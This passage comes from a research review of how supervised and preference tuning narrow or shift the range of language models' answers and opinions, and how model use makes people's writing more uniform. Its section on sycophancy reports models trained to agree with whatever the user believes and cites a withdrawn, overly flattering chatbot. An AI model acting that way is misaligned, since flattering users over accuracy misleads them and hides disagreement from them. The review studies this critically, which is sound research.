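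Imitation does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small chat models on people's survey answers and human-written programs. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt match (for programs, their average similarity). The model's figure divided by the human figure is 1 when the model is as varied as people are, and 2 when it has half as many effective choices.

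Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. On the programs the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were *more* varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. A theorem explains why this has to happen if the fit becomes good enough:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Let $p$ be the distribution of human answers, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the collision probability, which is the chance that two independently drawn answers match. SFT reduces the divergence between $p$ and $q$. Suppose people choose equally among five answers, so that $C(p)=0.2$. If the divergence falls to 0.01, $C(q)$ is at most 0.3, which means the model has at least 3.3 effective answers.

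Training on more examples made Springer and colleagues' models less varied but brought Skobelev and colleagues' models closer to human variety. These results are consistent because the models moved towards their data in both cases. Springer and colleagues used narrow instruction examples, while Skobelev and colleagues used broad data from the population itself. Broader examples can correct narrowing caused by narrow examples, but Skobelev and colleagues note that narrowing built into a preference objective persists however many comparisons a developer collects.

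Imitation doesn't explain everything, though. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and over half contained a lighthouse. One of the four models was an Olmo, whose training data are public. Of the nearly 79,000 stories that Olmo 3 was trained on after pretraining, fewer than 4% contained any of the 11 words. A model that faithfully copied those stories would use the words about as rarely.

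The comparison is a little unfair because many of the training stories are fan fiction, where the request already determines the names. The share could be higher among replies to requests that give no details. Still, the gap is very large, and the words become more common at each stage of training. They occur in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but don't test, that models may be defaulting to the safest stories, away from copyrighted characters and adult content.

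### A taste for the familiar

If a model were trained on one person's judgements, with no pooling, its answers might still become less varied if that person tended to prefer conventional text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They draw on psychological research which finds that people like familiar things and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process.

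To measure it they needed a number for how typical a text is, and used the probability that a base model gives it. They then wrote the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. The test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Going from one standard deviation below the average to one above it in relative typicality raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

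One correct answer can be clearer, better organised or more complete than another, and a base model might well give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing. The same problem affects a broader check, in which base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52–62% of pairs across four preference datasets. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgements, so if this is a bias, AI judges seem to share it.

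What the bias does to a trained model follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Putting the reward above into it gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, their relative probabilities after training depend only on the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\gamma}$. Since $\gamma$ is above 1, training makes the common answers even more common. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and a joke that started out twice as likely as an equally good one would end up about 100 times as likely.

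That calculation greatly overstates the effect, because the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 in the formula. This lowers $\gamma$ to about 1.06, so the two-to-one lead grows only to 2.1 to one. The effect is still in the same direction, but the estimates don't show that it is large enough to produce the collapse that people observe.

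A general preference for common text also doesn't obviously explain the lighthouse stories, because "Elias" and "lighthouse" are rare in pretraining data. The words might still be typical of replies to "Write a story", but we can't tell that from word counts.

Typicality bias could explain the loss instead of pooling, but not instead of maximising. The exponent grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so a slight preference for familiar answers does more harm under harder optimisation, just as a slight majority does. Typicality bias also limits what fairer voting could achieve, because if nearly everyone leans towards the conventional answer, a separate model for each person would lean that way too.

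### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The paper's remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives a typical distribution when asked for a distribution, which contains several jokes.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompt produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request on creative tasks. In Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, the diversity score fell from 22.5% in the base version to 5.3% after DPO. The paper's prompt raised it to about 15%, two thirds of the base level, so much of the diversity that tuning hides is still in the model.

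It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute, since any request for a list discourages repetition. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for plain lists and 62.5 for lists with probabilities, so asking for a list accounted for about 89% of the gain. For poems and stories, it accounted for about 60–65%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When asked for up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid ones without probabilities and 84% with them, while a small Llama model did about equally well either way.

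Character names are one example of what users could gain. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Choosing among these sets cut repetition of names across stories by 89% on average. Banning the overused names worked badly because the models started overusing other names.

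Asking a model for a list of answers would bring out hidden variety whether SFT, DPO or a rater's taste had hidden it, so the method's success is not evidence that typicality bias in particular caused the narrowing.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Tuned models can sometimes describe the right spread of answers but fail to produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, answered A in all 200 calls, though it gave the 70–30 split correctly when asked to describe it. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it picked 37 in 52%.

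A test on survey questions is more informative than one where the prompt states how opinion is split, since describing a stated split is easy. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 American opinion questions in the roles of 100 different people and compared the pooled answers with the real results. On average, 46% of the responses would have had to move to another option to match. When they asked the model to estimate the distribution without any roles, the figure was 22%. The model therefore had more information about how opinion was divided than its answers in those roles showed.

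Jang and colleagues also repeated the sampling tasks on models before and after tuning. Base models weren't good at these tasks either, with an average error of about 0.20, where 0 is perfect. Tuning raised this to 0.34 for Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen. Mistral's error more than doubled even though its developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF. Further pretraining on code didn't make a Qwen model worse. In OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after SFT and 0.41 after DPO, so the two stages added almost the same amount, and it reached 0.44 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

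### The share that approval can bear

Preference tuning accounts for very different shares of the loss in different models. By the stage figures above, DPO accounts for about 6% of the net loss in Olmo 3's Think line, 35% in its Instruct line, and a little under half in Zephyr and OLMo-2. For contested questions and stories in the Instruct line, the share is about a seventh. The measures differ, so averaging these shares would not be meaningful.

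These shares could understate the role of approval. SFT came first in every case and may have removed variety that DPO would have removed anyway. The example answers used in SFT also came largely from other chat models, most of which had been preference-tuned, so a model that imitates them can pick up the effects of approval indirectly. Nobody has measured how much of the SFT loss arises this way.

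They could also overstate it, since the DPO stage removes errors and reflects the tastes of individual judges. Much of this "approval" was not human, since GPT-4 supplied the comparisons for Zephyr and many of Olmo 3's pairs involved no judge. In the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF on human comparisons narrowed the range of answers, but that doesn't show whether the cause was pooling judgments, maximising approval or a taste the judges shared.

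The effect of averaging over raters has been tested least. The power law from votes to odds shows that it could matter a great deal when raters disagree, but none of these experiments varied the number of raters or compared a pooled score with individual ones. On present evidence, approval training causes some of the loss of variety but is usually not the largest cause, and the part due to averaging is unknown. Olmo 3 had already lost about half of its variety in stories and two thirds of its variety on contested questions before its preference stage, so a developer who replaced only that stage, even with a perfectly fair one, would still start from a model with those losses.

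## Whether models' opinions converge, and on whose

A model that argues for compulsory voting every time someone asks about it gives one opinion where people hold several. If rival companies' models do the same, the models have also converged with one another. We can't infer from either fact whether the public agrees. The shared opinion could be the public's average, the view of a few dozen raters, or something the models learned from text that no rater ever judged.

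"Average" is ambiguous too. If 60% of people favour compulsory voting, a model could preserve the public's split by arguing for it in 60% of its answers. It could also lose that split, either by arguing for compulsory voting every time, which optimising hard for a pooled score would encourage, or by taking a middle position that hardly anyone holds.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer letter with the share of respondents who chose that answer.

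Survey options usually have an order, so the comparison used the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. With $N$ options, the score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" scores 0.67. One that spreads its probability equally over the four options scores 0.83, although it knows nothing about public opinion. High scores on this measure can therefore come from indecision.

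Base models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 for how closely their answers matched those of Americans grouped by ideology or income. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, but the older base model davinci matched liberals' answers more closely (0.77 against 0.72). Liberals disagree among themselves, and text-davinci-003 mostly gave their most common answer. When Santurkar and colleagues shifted each group's answers towards its most common one, text-davinci-003 matched the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates well. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

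The theory of maximising would predict that pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate approval training. The OpenAI models differed in other ways, and AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. They asked one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys and measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still be far from American opinion on a particular question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of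 Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

This model's answers may resemble American opinion because the people who supplied its feedback were mostly North Americans, or equally because its pretraining text was mostly in English. Durmus and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which makes the pretraining text the more likely explanation.

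### Base and tuned models since then

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three pairs of recent open models, each a base model and its tuned version, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one task, a model answered in its own words as though an interviewer were questioning it, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, the model estimated what share of people had chosen each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real results, so lower is better. An equal split over the options would score 0.582.

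| Model | Answers as individuals: base | Answers as individuals: tuned | Estimates of the shares: base | Estimates of the shares: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Two of the three tuned models gave answers further from the public's than an equal split among the options, even at a high temperature meant to increase variety. The same models estimated public opinion at least as well as their base versions did. So after tuning, the models could still estimate fairly well how people disagree, but their own answers showed little of that disagreement. Jang and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o.

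Six of the seven conditions behind these averages asked the model to speak as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, so the averages reflect role-playing more than the models' default answers. The base models also did better in the seventh condition, which named no group. Their lead is less impressive on a measure that ignores the order of the options, where they beat an equal split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The tuned models also made the groups about twice as different from one another as they really are, so their answers could be too uniform within a group and still differ too much between groups.

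These pairs don't show which stage of tuning was responsible. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

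SFT set most of the models' positions, and did so early. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and its share of neutral ones hardly changed. These shifts matched the opinions in the datasets, although neither dataset had been chosen for its opinions. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

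Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed the positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal. That is fair for abortion, where neutral answers fell by 5 to 13 points depending on the method, but it understates the shift on climate change, where they fell by 10 to 24 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the comparisons gave the model little signal about which position to take.

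To test that explanation, they made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the pairs favoured support, DPO raised one model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. When they favoured opposition, which the model had seldom expressed after SFT, the model moved only part of the way towards it. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, barely changed the answers in either direction unless the KL penalty was weak.

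Preference data that include both sides' answers can still produce a model that favors one side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

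On questions covered in training, all five routes exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it sided with either group. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues counted the model's full probabilities instead of just its top answer. SFT alone also produced it, although a model that imitated the data perfectly would reproduce the 70–30 mix. Training can therefore enlarge a majority even when it doesn't maximise approval. When the models reasoned before answering, their positions stayed roughly in proportion to the data.

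Even with fairer voting at the preference stage, the finished model may keep a lean it acquired earlier. After SFT had given a model a strong preference for one party, DPO on a balanced dataset left that preference nearly intact, but a second round of SFT on balanced data removed it.

### Fifteen thousand people and twenty-one models

People mostly ask chatbots about things other than the politics and morality that polls cover. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied the values in answers to everyday requests, such as how to talk to one's mother or which electronic toys to buy for a five-year-old niece. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region.

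Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts in a local language and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model made by Meta, which ran the study. The researchers picked the other three to differ in values, with two leaning towards opposite ends of a scale and the third balanced.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. A reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", for instance, could affirm the user's faith or simply say that healing takes time. The second scale runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy,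 tolerance and participation in public life.

The secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's score on a scale was the average over their choices. The distribution of scores was similar in all five countries. Scores clustered around "balanced", but people within each country varied widely, with many far from the middle in every direction.

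Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned more to one side than the balanced answer did. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 80–91% of the answers shown to participants, depending on the scale and the language. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values, even though Indian participants' scores were similar to those of other participants.

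The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers fit the preferences of only 41% of people. To get it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored lower on at least one scale, but they wouldn't necessarily dislike the answers.

The scoring makes the contrast between people and models look sharper than it is. A person who always chose the balanced answer scored 0.5, but a model whose answers were only slightly more secular than the balanced ones could score 1, because the judge recorded a tie only when it was exactly undecided about which was more secular. The scores therefore show that models lean consistently in one direction, but not how far.

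The other problem is that people's scores are based on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts used these two scales, or seven per scale if the two were equally common. The main analysis also excluded default answers, which Americans chose 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per scale. Even if everyone picked at random among the three remaining answers, their averages would spread widely around 0.5 (standard deviation about 0.24). Each model's score is averaged over all the prompts, so it is much less noisy. Some of the variety among people must be real, but the plotted scores exaggerate it.

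### Would averaging lead there?

Suppose that people judge the three hand-picked answers by their values alone. A third of the people are traditional, a third balanced and a third secular, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own position. The balanced answer beats each of the others two to one, and it wins under both the Borda count and majority rule. With hard optimisation, the model would give nearly everyone the balanced answer.

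The models' answers are alike, but they differ from the survey respondents' answers. If the survey measures what people want, averaging this population's approval wouldn't by itself have produced the models' values. The raters developers hired may have had different preferences from the public. The difference may also have come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, as Bhatia and colleagues' results would suggest.

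The excluded choices, in which raters picked the model's default answer, complicate this conclusion. Raters chose the default, one of four answers on offer, 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Choosing at random would have given 25%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices when measuring values, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression and so gave one end of the scale two answers. But these choices are the most relevant in the study for judging what approval training would do, because they show how often people preferred the model's usual kind of answer. Including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular values.

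People may have chosen the default answer for reasons other than its values. Llama wrote it as a plain reply to the request, but wrote the other answers under an instruction to reflect different perspectives, which could have made them sound contrived. If people found the default clearer or more useful, a reward model trained on their choices would still give its secular values a higher score. Pooled approval could then move a model towards values that the public doesn't especially favour. But Llama had already been through preference tuning, so the default's popularity could be a result of approval training, and it doesn't show where the values originally came from.

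### Candidates that all lean the same way

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. If a model almost never writes a traditional answer, a rater who would prefer one has to pick a secular one, and the data record a preference for that answer. Training on that choice doesn't make traditional answers more likely, so the next round of candidates is no more varied. This problem is separate from the one explained in an earlier section, where near-copies in a candidate set can distort the pooled score.

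Zhang and colleagues checked how often this would happen by drawing four answers to each prompt from the same model, about the most that raters usually compare. On average across the models, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

Their remedy is to have one model write all four candidates together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction specifies no particular values, yet coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%.

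To test whether better candidate answers lead to different models, the researchers built three datasets using prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations about values. In the first, a single Llama model wrote each candidate independently. The second kept PRISM's original candidates, from 21 models. The third used the new method with a single model. A GPT-4o judge then played a rater who always preferred one end of a scale, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the same judge found the smaller model's answers closer to the target value after SFT and DPO than before either. A score of 50% means no change.

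| Value the judge preferred | Independent candidates, one model | Independent candidates, 21 models | Deliberately different candidates, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The experiment tested four ways of adapting the models, from examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. Deliberately different candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with examples in its prompt and a preference for survival values. Zhang and colleagues say the methods fail with ordinary candidates. That is a little too strong, since several methods reached around 60% when the candidates came from 21 models. Still, the results were clearly better with candidates from one model instructed to vary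 its answers than with candidates sampled independently from 21 models.

Using the same judge for labelling and scoring helps isolate the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show that people would notice the same changes. The simulated raters also all had the same preference. In a real population, varied candidates would let both traditional and secular raters express their preferences, but an ordinary reward model would then combine their choices into one score. The survey suggests that the balanced answer would probably score highest. Better candidates could therefore change which opinion a model ends up expressing without making it express a wider range of opinions.

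Zhang and colleagues later collected real comparisons that could help with this. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so researchers can see how divided raters are on those prompts. They can't see this in datasets with one rater per prompt.

Bhatia and colleagues' findings independently support the feedback loop, because DPO changed their models' opinions a lot only when the paired answers took opposite positions.

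### Agreeing with everyone

Approval training can also make a model's answers less alike, because it can teach the model to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency called sycophancy. Suppose one user writes "I think voting should be compulsory, don't you?" and another writes that compulsory voting is an outrage. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the model that earns the most approval supports compulsory voting in the first conversation and opposes it in the second.

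Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it happens. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the view stated in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. For the best model under a KL penalty, they prove that the rate of agreement changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

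where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, over the starting model's answers. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the same answers. (Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. When the penalty is strong, this comes down to whether they have the higher average reward. A model that never agreed to begin with has no agreeing answers for training to reinforce, so it doesn't change.

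A slight bias among raters toward agreement can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model agrees with each of the two users half the time, and 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that disagrees. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best model agrees with each user 88% of the time, and the chance that the two users receive opposite answers rises from 50% to 79%. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where a 55–45 vote became near-certainty, but here it makes the answers to different people less alike.

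Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average reward is higher for agreement when the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are above zero. The average can be below zero even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction.

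This bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can favour opposite positions on the same topic depending on the user, and including both sides of a debate in the training data doesn't remove it. Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's belief. If they share the belief, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating. The overly flattering model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 fits the conjecture, but it is one case with several possible causes.

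To see how common the reward gap is, they wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or doubts a right one. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

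So on most factual prompts the reward favoured correcting the user. The experiment didn't include contested opinions, where the result might be different because a rater has no accurate answer to weigh against the pleasure of agreement. Sycophancy also depends on the prompt revealing a view. Someone who asks for a travel plan or a neutral account of compulsory voting gives the model nothing to agree with and gets its default answer. A model can therefore be sycophantic in one conversation and give the same answer as every other model in the next.

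It is also debatable whether this kind of variety is worth having. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a model that mirrors each user can reproduce the public's full range of opinion across its conversations without showing any user a view other than their own. In a small test on contested questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons, though they acknowledge that what counts as a good reason is open to dispute. Their argument doesn't depend on the test, because two people on opposite sides who each hear only agreement get different answers without learning why anyone disagrees.

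## Whether users' writing and opinions converge

Users can change or reject what a model writes, so more similar answers don't necessarily make users' own writing and opinions more similar. The evidence that users become more alike is fairly consistent for writing style and ideas, but mixed for opinions. Nearly all of it comes from comparing people who used a model with people who didn't, which can't separate the effect of preference tuning from the overall effect of using AI.

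### Style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed over 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance fell in all three sources. It had already been falling in the abstracts, and it then fell faster.

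Because many other things changed after 2022, Sourati and colleagues used a detector to estimate the share of each month's texts written by a model, then tested whether changes in that share predicted later changes in variance. That held for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not clearly for the news articles. The Reddit result is shaky because the test looked back over 20 months, which meant fitting about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data.

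The paper's headline figure, a 21–50% reduction in variance, comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro either rephrase them or correct their syntax and grammar. The variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction. In the other two, it fell by about a sixth when Gemini rephrased the Reddit texts, which could be chance, and rose by almost a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts.

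The experiment is good evidence that rewriting by a model makes style more uniform, but it tested only the case where the model rewrites everything and the writer accepts all of it. It also didn't include a base model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from preference tuning.

Rewriting also removed clues about the author. Classifiers trained to predict traits such as age and political affiliation from the original texts did about six percentage points worse on the rewritten ones and often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. Part of that drop may have occurred only because the classifiers weren't trained on text of this kind.

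### Ideas

Suggestions from a model can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found this in a study of 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) than stories by people who wrote alone. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored poorly on a creativity test beforehand.

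The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea and by 0.72 when they could get five. The scores of people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among people who used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a piece made with AI would be closer to the rest of its group than one made without AI about 59% of the time.

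The effect was strongest when the task set a specific problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip. A specific problem has fewer sensible solutions, so users may rely more on the model's first suggestions, which are often the same for everyone. Dolan also describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, who gave the same creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, so people who borrow from chatbots have a narrower range of ideas to choose from.

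A few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and the similarity seemed to persist. The reviewers call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, AI use changes how people come up with ideas, not only what they copy into their work. But every study in the review compared people using AI with people working alone, so a base model might have had the same effect.

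### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

One older experiment did include a base model. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3's base model (davinci), and one with a tuned version, InstructGPT (text-davinci-003). When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

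Writers used the two models in almost the same way, asking for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepting about 70% of them. The models supplied roughly a third of the text. To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped.

| Measure | Alone | With base GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
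|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity of the five suggestions offered together | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. The table uses one of four similarity thresholds, and essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four. These essays were also significantly more alike than essays written alone or with the base model. Using the base model made no significant difference compared with writing alone.

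Padmakumar and He could tell which text the writer had typed and which the model had supplied. The key points that writers contributed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with base GPT-3, and their own phrasing was no more repetitive than when they wrote alone. The essays converged because different people inserted similar text from the model. This is a much milder effect than people starting to think alike, although each writer used the models only briefly.

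This is the best evidence that tuning, and not just AI use, makes people's writing more uniform, but it has clear weaknesses. The differences are small, and the main test treats essays as independent even though the same 38 people wrote several each. Tuning on feedback may not be the only cause, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which in Olmo 3 removed more variety than preference tuning did. The experiment also didn't test the effect of pooling raters' judgements, because it had no model tuned on one person's preferences.

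Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) names the experiment as its direct predecessor but instead examines how AI assistance affects the structure of student essays. A replication would be fairly cheap now, because writers could work with the published base, SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3.

### Positions people take in writing

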